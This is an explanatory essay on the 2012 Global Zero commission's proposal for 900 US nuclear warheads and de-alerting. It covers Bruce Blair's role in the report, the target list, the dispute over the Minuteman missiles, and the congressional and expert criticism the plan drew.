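# The 2012 Global Zero US Nuclear Policy Commission report and Bruce Blair's part in it

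## The commission, its members and Bruce Blair's role

In May 2012 a commission of Global Zero, a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, proposed that the United States cut its arsenal by about 80 percent, to 900 weapons, by 2022. Under the proposal, the country would scrap its land-based long-range missiles and need one to three days to prepare its remaining weapons for launch. General James Cartwright, who had commanded US nuclear forces and retired from the Marine Corps in 2011, chaired the commission. Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer turned scholar and a co-founder of Global Zero, directed the study, published as *Modernizing U.S. Nuclear Strategy, Force Structure and Posture*.

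### The American arsenal in 2012

The US stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and had shrunk to about 5,000 by the time Madelyn Creedon (2013), an assistant secretary of defense, testified to the Senate. The lower figure excludes thousands of retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Former STRATCOM Head Calls for Cuts*.

Some of the 5,000 warheads were deployed, meaning they were assigned to missiles and bombers in service. Others were reserve warheads, kept in storage and needing weeks or months to return to service. A smaller group were tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range arms meant for a regional war, some of which the United States kept in Europe. The long-range, or strategic, weapons had three kinds of delivery system, together called the triad: Minuteman III intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos,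 submarines carrying Trident missiles, and B-52 and B-2 bombers. The commission's dyad kept two of the three, submarines and bombers.

All three parts of the triad were aging. In the House Armed Services Committee's *The U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (2013), the record of a March 2013 hearing, Representative Mike Rogers said the main bomber had entered service in 1955, the ICBM force in 1970 and the submarines in 1981. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Examining the Proper Size of the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2013), the record of a July 2012 hearing on the commission's ideas, Senator Dianne Feinstein said the plan for new weapons and delivery systems would cost $215 billion over ten years. Cartwright told her that each replacement was a 50-year decision, so the debate over the force of 2022 also concerned what to start buying.

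New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, required each side to have no more than 1,550 deployed strategic warheads by 2018. By Creedon's figures, the American count was 1,654 and the Russian count 1,480 on 1 March 2013. The treaty didn't limit reserve or tactical weapons, and it counted each bomber as one warhead however many bombs it could carry, so it covered only about a third of the American stockpile. In his 2013 testimony, Blair put the number of American tactical weapons at 700. Most of the rest, well over 2,000 warheads, was in reserve.

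The commission's figure of 900 covered every warhead the United States would own. Only half would be deployed, so the figure to compare with the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads is 450. People on both sides of the debate overlooked this. At the 2013 hearing, Representative Jim Cooper, who was sympathetic to the proposal, compared 900 with 1,550. Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official and a persistent critic of the proposal, answered with a range of 1,700 to 2,200 that he had helped to work out in government, which also counted only deployed warheads.

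Everything the commission wrote deals with launch on warning, the analysts' term for launching missiles after satellites and radars report incoming warheads but before the warheads land. The US military calls it "launch under attack." Minuteman silos do not move and Russia knows where they are, so a president could save the missiles from a large attack only by ordering a launch on warning. This requires forces that can launch immediately, as US forces could in 2012. Cartwright and his fellow commissioner Thomas Pickering told the Senate Appropriations Committee that crews needed about two minutes to fire a Minuteman and about fifteen to fire from a submarine on alert patrol. De-alerting means changing the weapons or the procedures so that a launch takes hours or days.

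### Global Zero and the five commissioners

More than a hundred political, military and civic figures launched Global Zero in Paris in December 2008 to seek the phased and verified elimination of all nuclear weapons. In 2009, a Global Zero commission with 23 members, more than the 2012 commission had, published a timetable. The United States and Russia would first agree to cut their arsenals to 1,000 total warheads each. They would then cut them to 500 each by 2021, provided that the other nuclear states froze their stockpiles and later reduced them in proportion. All nuclear states would reach zero by 2030.

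The 2012 proposal looks restrained against that timetable. It called for 900 American warheads in 2022, while the campaign had earlier hoped for 500 by 2021. Its justification also differed. Cartwright and Pickering described the commission's goal as finding the strategy, forces and posture that best suited American security in the 21st century. The members began with the threats, from a deliberate attack by a state to nuclear terrorism. They asked what nuclear weapons could do about each one, and what missile defenses, conventional forces, allies and diplomacy could do instead. They then weighed the benefits and risks of deeper cuts and slower launch procedures, and designed a force based on that assessment. They called the force "illustrative" and invited argument about its make-up.

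A reader could accept this argument and still want to stop at 900 weapons rather than go to zero. Critics doubted that the two aims could be separated so cleanly. When Representative Trent Franks asked Blair in 2013 whether any number would be too low, Blair replied that Global Zero's goal was phased reductions by all the nuclear powers, and Franks took that as his answer.

Two of the commissioners, Richard Burt and Chuck Hagel, had worked for the campaign from its early days, and in 2009 they met the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, in Moscow to discuss Global Zero's agenda. Burt had negotiated arms control agreements for the United States. Hagel had been a Republican senator from Nebraska, and Congress was still arguing about the proposal a year after it appeared because he became secretary of defense in early 2013. Pickering had been ambassador to Russia, India, Israel and the United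 Nations, among other posts, and then the State Department's under secretary for political affairs. Jack Sheehan was, like Cartwright, a retired Marine general.

Cartwright was the member who drew attention. From 2004 to 2007 he led US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for the nuclear forces and for planning their use. He then served four years as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest post in the American military, and left less than a year before the commission published its report. Desmond Butler reported in his Associated Press story on the release, *Panel calls for steep cuts in US nukes*, that Cartwright was known to be close to President Obama, whose administration was then weighing its own reductions.

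The report's recommendations were less new than Cartwright's endorsement of them. The Arms Control Association traced similar recommendations back to a 1997 report by the National Academy of Sciences. Mark Schneider, a retired Pentagon official who thought the plan dangerous, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Zero Deterrent?* (2012) that arms control groups had proposed such things before, but never with the endorsement of a recent top general who had held Cartwright's nuclear responsibilities. Feinstein said at her hearing that the names on the report had caught her eye. Cartwright's endorsement made it hard to dismiss the proposal as the work of people who had never seen a war plan, but it couldn't settle whether 900 warheads were enough, and other commanders disagreed with him.

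### Blair's career and earlier proposals

Between 1970 and 1974, Blair served in the Air Force as a Minuteman launch control officer, one of the people who would have turned the keys, and as a support officer for Strategic Air Command's airborne command post. He later said that the codes meant to lock the Minuteman force against unauthorized launch were all set to zeros in those years, although military leaders had assured Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who wanted the locks, that they were in place. For the rest of his life, Blair remained interested in how nuclear launch systems work in practice, as opposed to how presidents and defense secretaries believe they work.

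From 1982 to 1985 Blair worked at the congressional Office of Technology Assessment on a study of whether the government could communicate with its strategic forces. He received a doctorate in operations research from Yale in 1984 and was a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, from 1987 to 2000. When the commission reported, he was president of the World Security Institute, a nonprofit. He did not join Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security until May 2013. He died in 2020.

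Much of what the commission recommended had been in Blair's writing for nearly two decades. *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* came out in 1993. Two years later he published *Global Zero Alert for Nuclear Forces*, thirteen years before the campaign took the name Global Zero, though "zero" in the title referred to weapons on alert, not weapons in existence. In 1999 he and several colleagues, including Harold Feiveson and the physicist Frank von Hippel, produced *The Nuclear Turning Point*, a book that combined deep cuts with de-alerting, as the commission did in 2012. The MacArthur Foundation gave him a fellowship the same year for his work on de-alerting. In 2001 he joined von Hippel, the physicist Richard Garwin and others in *Toward True Security*, a proposal for a smaller American force off alert that the Union of Concerned Scientists published, and in 2008 the group followed it with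 ten steps for the next president.

Blair wrote his last pieces before the commission with Matthew McKinzie, an American physicist, and three retired Russian officers, Victor Esin, Valery Yarynich and Pavel Zolotarev. *Smaller and Safer*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010, set out a plan for American and Russian nuclear forces. *One Hundred Nuclear Wars*, published in *Science & Global Security* in 2011, addressed the worry that such plans might tempt one side to strike first. It modeled nuclear exchanges between the two countries, assuming that both arsenals were smaller than the existing ones and off alert, and that limited missile defenses were in place. It concluded that deterrence would remain stable.

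Stability here means that neither country could gain by striking first, because the victim would keep enough weapons to retaliate. Each of the three assumptions makes that harder. A smaller force leaves fewer survivors, a force off alert cannot escape by launching on warning, and defenses stop some of the warheads fired in retaliation. Stability therefore depends heavily on the defenses being "limited". Defenses that can stop 50 warheads hardly matter if 1,000 survive a first strike, but they halve the retaliation if only 100 survive. Blair and his colleagues had shown at most that small forces off alert could be stable while defenses stayed modest. The same condition applied to the 2012 commission's proposals, which called for both small forces and better missile defenses.

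### Who wrote the report

The title page lists Blair as study director, separately from the five commissioners, and the House Armed Services Committee kept the distinction when it reprinted the document. Others disagreed about whether he was an author. Butler counted him as one in the Associated Press story, while the Arms Control Association named only the commissioners. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank opposed to the plan, wrote of "six co-authors," a count that must include Blair. Feinstein spoke of Cartwright and Pickering as the authors, perhaps because they were the two appearing before her.

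The participants' own statements tend to go against Butler and Heritage. In a January 2013 statement defending Hagel, released by Global Zero (2013), Burt, Cartwright, Pickering and Sheehan called themselves his co-authors and did not mention Blair. Two months later Blair told the House committee in writing that Cartwright had chaired the report and co-authored it with Hagel, Pickering, Burt and Sheehan, and that the decision to recommend negotiated cuts was "the unanimous consensus of these commissioners."

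Rogers, who chaired the House subcommittee, treated Blair's role as larger than this. In his written questions he referred to the report "you led" and attributed its sentences to Blair personally. At the hearing he pointed out that about half the footnotes cited Blair's writings, and asked why. Blair did not dispute the count and answered, "Because I have done the most analytical and scholarly work in this area." He added that the cited works drew on many other experts, some of whom disagreed with him. Blair also said "we" when he described the work, as in "we looked at all the options" and "we based the 900-warhead arsenal" on submarines and B-2 bombers.

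The proposal was harder to attack as the work of a former head of Strategic Command and a sitting defense secretary than as the work of a career advocate of de-alerting, so Blair had reason to play down his part in it and Rogers had reason to stress it. A few years later, Global Zero answered the Trump administration's nuclear posture review with an alternative that it credited to Blair by name, in partnership with Princeton, and listed Cartwright and Pickering as endorsers. The organization was evidently willing to call Blair an author when he was one, but it may equally have seen more advantage, in 2012, in putting the generals first.

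None of these people said who drafted which passage, so any more detailed attribution is inference. Blair directed the study, the notes draw heavily on his scholarship, and he had been proposing deep cuts together with de-alerting since the 1990s. He likely supplied most of the analysis of alert postures and much of the prose. The chapters on missile defense and conventional forces probably owe more to Cartwright. When Rogers asked how many interceptors the plan would need and how "hardening" would work, Blair wrote that these questions lay within the commissioners' expertise, "particularly Gen. (ret.) Cartwright," and that he could not answer without consulting them.

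The list of targets, which assigns warheads to Russia, China and three smaller states, is the hardest part to attribute. Schneider presumed in Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was Cartwright's, since Cartwright had overseen US targeting for several years. But Blair also knew about targeting. He told the House committee that planners had once set aside ten weapons for a command post, but needed only two after an intelligence breakthrough.

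## The proposed arsenal: 900 warheads and no land-based missiles

The commission proposed a force for 2022 of 720 warheads for Trident missiles on submarines and 180 bombs for 18 B-2 bombers, with half the warheads and half the bombs in reserve. Cartwright gave these figures to the Senate Appropriations Committee in July 2012.

| Delivery system | Deployed | Reserve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trident missiles on ten submarines | 360 | 360 | 720 |
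| Bombs for 18 B-2 bombers | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Total | 450 | 450 | 900 |

The United States would scrap Minuteman, cancel the missile's replacement, and give up its tactical weapons and nuclear cruise missiles. Any B-52s it kept would carry only conventional arms. The Navy would build ten new submarines instead of twelve, and the Air Force would equip perhaps 30 of its new bombers for nuclear missions. The commissioners wanted Russia to accept the same ceiling of 900 warheads in a treaty that let each side choose its own mix of weapons.

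### How many warheads would be at sea

Two of the ten submarines would be in overhaul. The other eight would carry 45 warheads each, for a total of 360. On an ordinary day, six of them would be at sea with 270 warheads between them. Loading the reserve warheads would double each submarine's load to 90. Physics Today's *Overhaul US and Russian nuclear forces, says report* (2012) misreported the 270 warheads as 270 missiles with up to four warheads each, which could mean as many as 1,080 warheads, more than the entire proposed arsenal of 900.

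Critics disputed the figure of six submarines at sea. According to *The Future of America's Strategic Deterrent*, a presentation by the Washington defense think tank CSBA, the Navy had 14 missile submarines, of which ten were available and four or five were on patrol. At that rate, with eight submarines available, three or four would be on patrol, carrying 135 to 180 warheads. Payne gave the same range in his written testimony, as did Schneider in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

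The range may be too low for 2022. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear forces, expected the last mid-life refueling to end in about 2020, after which every remaining submarine would be available. If ten boats were available and patrolled at the old rate, four or five would be on patrol at a time, carrying 180 to 225 warheads. CSBA also counted only boats on patrol, although submarines on their way to patrol areas are also at sea and hard to find. Even so, to keep six boats out with 270 warheads, the Navy would have had to work a smaller fleet harder than it had worked the larger one.

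### What the warheads were for

Schneider set out the commission's target list in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The list assigned two warheads to each missile silo in Russia and China, and 80 warheads to Moscow.

| Country | Nuclear and other mass-destruction weapons | Leadership command posts | War-supporting industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 325 | 110 | 136 | 571 |
| China | 85 | 33 | 136 | 254 |
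| North Korea, Iran and Syria | – | – | – | 40 each, 120 in all |
| Total | | | | 945 |

Schneider objected that the commission had assigned 945 warheads out of an arsenal of 900. That shortfall matters only if the United States attacks all five countries at once. Physics Today described the list as an illustration of hypothetical conflicts. A war with China alone would require 254 warheads, slightly fewer than the 270 at sea. A single submarine could cover North Korea, Iran or Syria.

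Russia is the main difficulty because its target list requires 571 warheads, more than the entire deployed force of 450. The 270 at sea would cover less than half the list, and the critics' 135 to 180 would cover between a quarter and a third. To cover the rest, the United States would need reserve warheads, which would take weeks or months to load at bases that Russia would probably have attacked. Schneider added that the list counted the warheads assigned to targets but ignored how many would reach and destroy them. The commission set aside no warheads to suppress defenses, although Russia planned ten battalions of missile interceptors by 2020.

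But some of those 571 warheads would do little good in a retaliatory strike. The commission aimed 325 of them at Russian weapons, and after a Russian first strike many of the silos would be empty. Without those 325, the Russian list falls to 246, few enough for the commission's six boats to cover but too many for the critics' three or four. The commissioners had kept a traditional target list but designed a force that was too small, and too slow to launch, to carry out the most demanding strikes on it.

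The same list supports what Cartwright and Pickering told the senators: "It is not a city-busting strategy." Half the warheads they assigned to Russia and China were for weapons sites. They rejected the approach of Robert McNamara, who in the 1960s measured the adequacy of American forces by whether they could kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Payne thought that small forces would inevitably push planners toward threatening civilians, or toward a set of military targets too small to deter.

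The distinction concerns how planners choose targets, and it would have saved few people in Moscow. Refineries, factories and command posts are often in cities, and the commission set aside 272 of its warheads for industrial targets. According to *Strategic Turn*, an article on American and Russian nuclear thinking, a Cold War plan assigned 60 hydrogen bombs to Odessa, a port of about a million people, because planners had added up the warheads needed for each target there.

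### The argument over Minuteman

Cartwright and Pickering gave the Senate Appropriations Committee two reasons to eliminate the land-based missiles. First, Minuteman depended on launch on warning, which they estimated gave the president at most 12 minutes to decide. Second, the president could not fire Minuteman alone, because the major attack plans divided the targets among the missile forces, and covering them all meant launching Trident missiles too.

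Their second reason was that a Minuteman, which flies in an arc from its silo over the far north, must cross Russia to reach China, North Korea or Iran. Russian officers watching it approach might conclude that it was aimed at them and retaliate. A submarine can move to fire from another direction, and the Navy could load some Trident missiles with a single warhead for a small strike.

Payne accepted the point about flight paths but thought it missed the weapon's purpose. He argued that a missile deters without being fired, so its path hardly matters. Cartwright answered that an enemy must believe the United States is willing to carry out its threat. His answer is persuasive for North Korea and Iran, since a president would hesitate to fire missiles across Russia at either one. But it doesn't reduce Minuteman's value against Russia itself, the one country with more targets than the commission's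 force could cover.

Payne also argued that a fast missile gives the president more time, because the order can come later. That would be true if the missile were safe while the president waited, but the Minuteman's vulnerability sets the 12-minute deadline.

General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, defended the silos on different grounds: "It's so that an adversary has to strike the homeland." An enemy who wanted to disarm the United States would have to explode hundreds of warheads on American soil, and could not hope the president would treat this as a limited attack. The commissioners replied that the best deterrent would ensure that no nuclear weapon ever struck the homeland.

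This reply does not fully answer Schwartz's point, because he wanted the required attack to be so large that nobody would attempt it, while the commissioners were considering what would follow if somebody did. Even without the silos, an enemy would still have bomber and submarine bases to target in the homeland, though the attack could be smaller.

Senator Jon Tester, who grew up near the Montana missile fields, asked why the commission would cut the cheapest part of the triad. Cartwright did not dispute the cost. He repeated his concern about missiles flying over Russia and said he would keep 25 to 50 long-range missiles with conventional warheads, which would need different basing. Tester also reminded him that he had endorsed the triad in 2009. That year Cartwright had told senators that he would be "very concerned" if the country went below 800 missiles and bombers, and his commission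 now proposed fewer than 300. Cartwright said that missile defenses, conventional long-range weapons, cyber weapons and underground protection for leaders had improved since then, but he conceded that the conventional missile was still in testing.

### Three to five places to hit

Payne worried more about how few targets an enemy would have to hit in a surprise attack. The American force of 2012 presented about 455: 450 silos, three bomber bases and two submarine bases. Eliminating the silos would leave five, and removing the nuclear B-52s as well might leave three. In 2009 a congressional commission led by two former defense secretaries, William Perry and James Schlesinger, had valued the silos for this reason. It judged that no small nuclear power, a group in which it included China, could destroy a significant share of the ICBMs.

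A surprise attack on three sites could destroy the submarines in port, the B-2s and the stored warheads. By Payne's figures, three successful strikes could destroy 80 to 85 percent of the 900 warheads. By the commission's own figure of 270 warheads at sea, the loss would still be 70 percent. These percentages apply to an attack without warning. In a crisis, the Navy could send more submarines to sea and the Air Force could disperse its bombers.

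Pickering told the hearing that Payne "plays a little fast and loose with our figures," and that submarines would remain a highly survivable deterrent over the ten years the commission had considered. Cartwright said that retaliation with 300 nuclear weapons would be catastrophic for any country. Payne agreed but doubted that about 200 surviving weapons, all on submarines, would give presidents enough flexibility to deter different enemies for decades.

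A small attack would make sense only to an enemy who believed that the United States, with more than a hundred warheads hidden at sea, would not respond to nuclear explosions on its own soil. That is hard to believe. Payne's argument was stronger for the long term, because the force depended so heavily on submarines staying hidden. *Minimum Deterrence SSBN Invulnerability* (2014), a study that the Pentagon later released, criticized proposals of this kind for assuming that submarines would survive and making no plans in case an enemy learned to find them. Pickering's answer covered ten years, but the new submarines would serve for several decades. According to CSBA, having more submarines and basing them on two oceans both make the force as a whole more survivable.

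### The reserve and the supply of plutonium

Reserve warheads insure against a defect that disables a whole type of warhead and against a sudden change in the threat. Feinstein said that the United States kept two or three in reserve for each one deployed and asked how the commission could manage with one. Cartwright answered that the old ratio came from a time when laboratories built each weapon as a single unit and had to replace it whole. He said that engineers could now keep spare components instead, and cited studies that supported keeping one reserve warhead, or slightly more, for each deployed one.

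The actual ratio of reserve to deployed warheads did fall that far. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counted 1,744 deployed and 1,964 reserve US warheads in 2022, or about 1.1 in reserve for each one deployed. But that reserve was more than four times as large as the 450 warheads the commission proposed. Cartwright also said that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, would need another 15 to 20 years to make all the components interchangeable, longer than the commission's 2022 deadline allowed.

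To guard against a sudden change in the threat, the commissioners relied on intelligence agencies, which they thought would detect any large build-up long before it left the United States outgunned. Cartwright wanted factories that could respond. Payne accepted that a better industrial base reduces the need for stored warheads, but he objected that the stored warheads would be vulnerable, so the plan would have no real reserve after a surprise attack.

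The factories' main task would be making pits, the plutonium cores that start a warhead's nuclear explosion. Cartwright and Pickering assumed that a pit lasts 50 years, so an arsenal of 900 warheads would need 18 new pits a year. They estimated that the existing plant at Los Alamos could normally make about 20 a year. Extra shifts could raise output to 40, and new equipment, which would take five or six years to install, might raise it to 80. They concluded that the country did not need the new multibillion-dollar plutonium building planned for Los Alamos.

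The commissioners considered an emergency in which a defect disabled one type of warhead. Because the plan reduced the number of types from seven to four, such a defect might disable a quarter of the arsenal, or 225 warheads. The laboratories might repair 120 a year by using new pits along with old ones taken from other warheads, and finish in about two years. The commissioners admitted that the margin was "not large."

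Senator Lamar Alexander said the director of Los Alamos had told him that the laboratory would struggle to make more than 30 pits a year. Cartwright replied that a second shift and more floor space would make up the shortfall. Thirty a year would be ample for routine replacement, but replacing 225 in the emergency would take more than seven years at that rate. The two-year estimate therefore depended on both the expansion and the reuse of old pits. The laboratories were still studying how much reuse was feasible. Cartwright agreed that the country would eventually need a new plutonium facility, but said it did not need one yet.

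### The claimed saving

The commissioners estimated that their plan would save $120 billion over 15 years, with about $100 billion coming from cuts to missiles, bombers and submarines and $20 billion from doing less work on warheads. The savings would average $8 billion a year, roughly a quarter of US spending on nuclear weapons, which a Stimson Center report cited by Feinstein put at $31 billion a year. Cartwright acknowledged that most of the savings were "cost avoidance," money the government had planned to spend but would not spend under the plan.

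The two submarines cut from the construction plan would account for only a modest part of this. CSBA reported official estimates of $93 billion to $102 billion for all twelve submarines. Two would cost about $16 billion at the average price, but cutting them would save less than that because the Navy must pay for the design however many it builds.

Payne called the claimed saving "at best a half truth." The commission relied on conventional weapons and missile defenses to take over some roles of the nuclear weapons it would cut, and he wanted their cost subtracted. He did not know what the net figure would be. Cartwright and Pickering gave the senators no price for the new conventional missile or the defenses, so their $120 billion estimate covers only savings in the nuclear budget and doesn't show whether total defense spending would fall. But some of the conventional spending would have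 gone ahead anyway, and Payne supported it as a complement to nuclear forces.

### Blair's alternative of 2018

Six years later Blair still wanted to scrap Minuteman, but he had changed much of the rest of the plan. In *The End of Nuclear Warfighting*, Blair, Sleight and Foley (2018) proposed a deployed force of five new submarines. Each would carry 128 warheads, eight on each of 16 missiles, for a total of 640, which they rounded to 650. Three submarines would normally be at sea with 384 warheads. Forty bombers would be held in reserve, with 450 warheads in central storage. The total of about 1,100 warheads was some 200 more than the commission had proposed.

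The largest change was in the targets. Blair and colleagues proposed to stop aiming at an opponent's nuclear forces and instead threaten its leadership and the sources of its wealth and power, including refineries, power plants, banking and transport. This left 445 aim points, compared with 905 if the United States kept targeting nuclear forces as well. They assumed that conventional and cyber weapons could deal with 30 percent of the 445, leaving about 310 for nuclear warheads. The 384 warheads at sea would be enough for these, so the new plan removed the mismatch between warheads and Russian targets in the commission's plan.

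Blair and colleagues proposed the change mainly to reduce the pressure to strike quickly. A planner who wants to destroy missiles must strike before the enemy fires them, which encourages both sides to shoot early in a crisis. Targets such as refineries can be struck later. The change also meant that the size of the American arsenal would no longer depend on the number of Russian missiles. They therefore wanted the United States to make its cuts whether or not Russia agreed to match them, whereas the 2012 commissioners had insisted on negotiation.

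The bombers were insurance against an enemy learning to track submarines, or a reactor flaw that kept the fleet in port. That partly answered the complaint that such plans assumed the submarines were safe. But losing one submarine at sea would remove a third of the new force's warheads on patrol, compared with a sixth under the 2012 plan. The new force also had 384 warheads at sea, and the commission had thought Russia would fear a decapitating strike if there were more than about 300. With weapons sites gone from the target list, the remaining targets were closer to civilian life, as Payne had predicted would happen with small arsenals.

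## Taking the remaining weapons off launch-ready alert

The commission also wanted to increase the time needed to launch the 450 warheads that the United States would keep deployed. Crews would need 24 to 72 hours, instead of minutes, to prepare them.

### Twelve minutes to decide

A missile launched from Russia reaches the United States in about half an hour. In *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Kristensen and McKinzie (2012) quoted the commission's account of how American officials would spend that time. Crews at the early-warning centers might have three minutes to judge whether the signals were real. A senior commander might then have 30 seconds to brief the president by telephone on the options and their consequences. The president would have at most 12 minutes to choose. Minuteman crews would need two more minutes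 to fire. The commission estimated that submarine crews would need 12 minutes, although Cartwright and Pickering told the Senate Appropriations Committee that they would need 15.

For Minuteman, these steps take 17.5 minutes in total. That fits within a half-hour flight, but missiles fired from nearby submarines arrive sooner. *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (Cartwright and Dvorkin 2015) puts the shortest flights at 15 minutes, which would leave the president less than ten minutes. Vladimir Dvorkin is a retired general who ran the research institute of Russia's land-based missile forces.

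The president has a deadline for ordering a launch because an incoming attack could destroy the Minuteman silos, and could kill the country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. Scrapping Minuteman would remove only the first danger, so a president who feared a decapitating strike would still feel pressure to order a launch early.

### How a false alarm could lead to a launch

In January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a four-stage research rocket off the northwestern coast of Norway to study the northern lights. Brown and Lewis write in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* that the launch set off Russia's early-warning system, and officials brought President Boris Yeltsin the suitcase used to command Russia's nuclear weapons. The rocket had come from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, and Cartwright and Dvorkin estimated that a missile fired from a submarine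 there would give Russian leaders only ten minutes to respond.

Yeltsin didn't launch, and Cartwright and Dvorkin conceded that no sensible leader would order a launch on warning over one missile or a few. A dangerous false alarm would have to look like a large attack, and they worried that hackers could now create such an alarm. They also pointed out that the last Russian satellites able to detect American launches had failed in late 2014. That left Russia with ground radars, which don't detect a missile until 10 to 15 minutes after launch.

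Deaile and Mauroni, who worked at an Air Force research center, answered in *The Need for Nuclear Alerts* (2015) that earlier false alarms had not led to war because leaders on both sides considered the political situation. That explains the outcome of the 1995 false alarm, which came when Russia had little reason to expect an attack. It is less reassuring about a false alarm during a crisis, when the political situation would make the warning more believable.

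Cartwright and Pickering argued that each country kept its forces ready because the other did. Missiles that can be launched within minutes of a warning can also be launched without one, so the United States could attack Russia by surprise. Such an attack could destroy almost all of Russia's nuclear forces unless Russia launched first, which gave Russia a reason to keep its own forces ready. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that the United States had 921 warheads on alert in 2012 and would need 516 to attack Russia's nuclear forces, while Russia had 893 on alert and would need 943 to attack American nuclear forces. Russia therefore had more reason to fear a surprise attack than the United States did.

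### One to three days, together with Russia

The commission wanted both countries to stand their forces down together. Cartwright told the senators that the preparation time would be 24 to 48 hours, shorter than in the written testimony, and said that the proposal involved "a lot of assumptions" that still needed work. He and Pickering insisted that de-alerting be reciprocal, and they expected existing verification methods to be adequate with some improvement. According to the Arms Control Association, however, the report itself allowed for matching presidential orders, negotiations or unilateral steps.

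Engineers had suggested many ways to slow a launch. Brown and Lewis listed several, including piling earth on the silos, removing warheads or guidance systems, and leaving certain electronic parts off a submarine's missile tubes. The *Hair Trigger Alert Policy Brief* recommends a simpler method for Minuteman missiles, which is to use the maintenance safety switch in each silo. Once a worker sets the switch, nobody can fire the missile until someone enters the silo and resets it.

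The commission proposed scrapping the silos, so it needed a way to take submarine missiles off alert, and submarines are much harder to inspect. Deaile and Mauroni thought that no country would let inspectors aboard. Verifying the change also conflicts with keeping the deterrent. If a crew can restore its missiles at sea, the submarine can still retaliate after an attack, but Russia cannot tell whether the crew has already restored them. Making the submarine return to port for its warheads would let inspectors count them, but an enemy could destroy the port.

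Britain had already tried the first arrangement. In 1998 its government announced that the one missile submarine it kept on patrol would need days of notice to fire, instead of minutes. A navy can evidently operate this way, but other countries have only Britain's word that it does. The government also refused to store the warheads ashore, because it thought this would make the force vulnerable and could push leaders into hasty decisions.

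### Why 270 warheads at sea

The second safeguard was a limit on the number of warheads on patrol. The commission cited Russian sources who believed that a decapitating strike on Russia would take about 300 American warheads on alert. It therefore planned to have 270 on patrol, on four submarines in the Pacific and two in the Atlantic. "The numbers are not there for the pre-emptive, decapitating strike," Cartwright said when he presented the report. The other 90 submarine warheads and the 90 bombs would be visibly off alert.

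The total of 270 warheads was only 30 below the threshold, a margin smaller than one submarine's load. If the Navy sent its other two available submarines to sea in a crisis, the total would rise to 360, passing the threshold just when Russian leaders were most nervous. Russian leaders might also count the 25 to 50 conventional long-range missiles that Cartwright wanted, which would raise the total from 270 to between 295 and 320.

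Leaders in Moscow had worried about decapitation for decades. In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system of missiles that carried radio equipment instead of warheads. After an attack, the missiles would fly over the country and broadcast the launch order to the surviving forces. Given that history, Russian leaders would probably want more reassurance than a margin of 30 warheads.

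### What would fill the delay

The United States would take its nuclear weapons off alert but keep its missile interceptors and conventional forces on constant alert. Cartwright and Pickering thought that these forces, together with cyber weapons and diplomacy, could give a president a day or two to settle a conflict before it became nuclear. They could do this against North Korea or Iran, but much less against Russia because, as Cartwright acknowledged, the United States had deliberately avoided building defenses against a large strategic attack, for the sake of stability. After a Russian attack, the president would have to rely on the submarines surviving until they were ready to fire.

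The most ambitious part of the plan was a long-range, conventionally armed missile that would carry a glider called the HTV-2. Cartwright and Pickering said it could hit almost any target in the world within an hour from bases in the United States, without flying over Russia. In 2012, only nuclear missiles could strike that far that quickly.

The HTV-2 never became a weapon. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, flew it in April 2010 and August 2011 and lost contact about nine minutes into each flight. Both failures came before the commission reported, and there was no third flight. The Pentagon turned to shorter-range Army and Navy gliders, which must be launched much closer to their targets.

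Technical failure was only one of the obstacles. The National Institute for Public Policy, the think tank where Schneider worked, found broad support for a fast conventional weapon with global range. But it concluded that progress had stalled because of fears that another country would mistake the weapon for a nuclear one and respond with nuclear weapons. That was a problem for the commission, which wanted to reduce the danger of false alarms. Routing the missile away from Russia would help, but Russian officers would still have to judge within minutes where it was going.

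A working HTV-2 could not have destroyed some targets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, Schneider cited a National Academy of Sciences count of 10,000 hard or deeply buried targets, mostly in hostile states, and doubted that conventional weapons could destroy many of them. In 1999 NATO bombed an underground airfield at Pristina, in Kosovo. Payne told the senators that 11 fighters came out of its tunnels and flew away hours after the bombing stopped.

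### The race to re-alert

Schneider also pointed out that the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations had all rejected de-alerting in their reviews of nuclear policy. George W. Bush and Obama had promised during their campaigns to take weapons off "hair-trigger" alert. In 2010, Obama's officials concluded that an adversary might attack before American forces had finished returning to alert.

Pentagon officials had made this argument since the 1990s. In 1999 Ted Warner, an assistant secretary of defense, told Congress that many de-alerting measures were impossible to verify. He said others, such as removing warheads, were verifiable but dangerous, because putting the warheads back in a crisis could set off "a dangerous chain of events." Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory called de-alerting extremely destabilizing in 1998, but it appears to have assumed that the United States would do it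 alone, so its study bears less directly on the commission's plan.

Kristensen and McKinzie called the race to re-alert a straw man. Both countries already planned to send more submarines to sea and load more warheads in a crisis, and each could mistake the other's steps for preparations to attack. Kristensen argued that a race lasting three months was much better than one lasting three hours. The commission's timetable of one to three days was much closer to three hours than to three months.

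They also noted that earlier warnings had proved wrong. In 1989 General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, cautioned that returning nuclear weapons to ships during a crisis could send an exaggerated signal. Two years later he ordered the weapons off the ships, and the United States also took its bombers off alert. Neither step led to a crisis. But the Minuteman missiles and the submarines stayed on alert, so the experience of 1991 is weak evidence of what would happen if everything came off alert at once.

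In reply, they also calculated that if both countries had taken their 2012 forces off alert and one had then attacked by surprise, 88 American or 37 Russian warheads would have survived in silos. Thirty-seven Russian warheads exploding over American cities could cause more than 115 million casualties. They concluded that a first strike would be suicidal even with both forces off alert.

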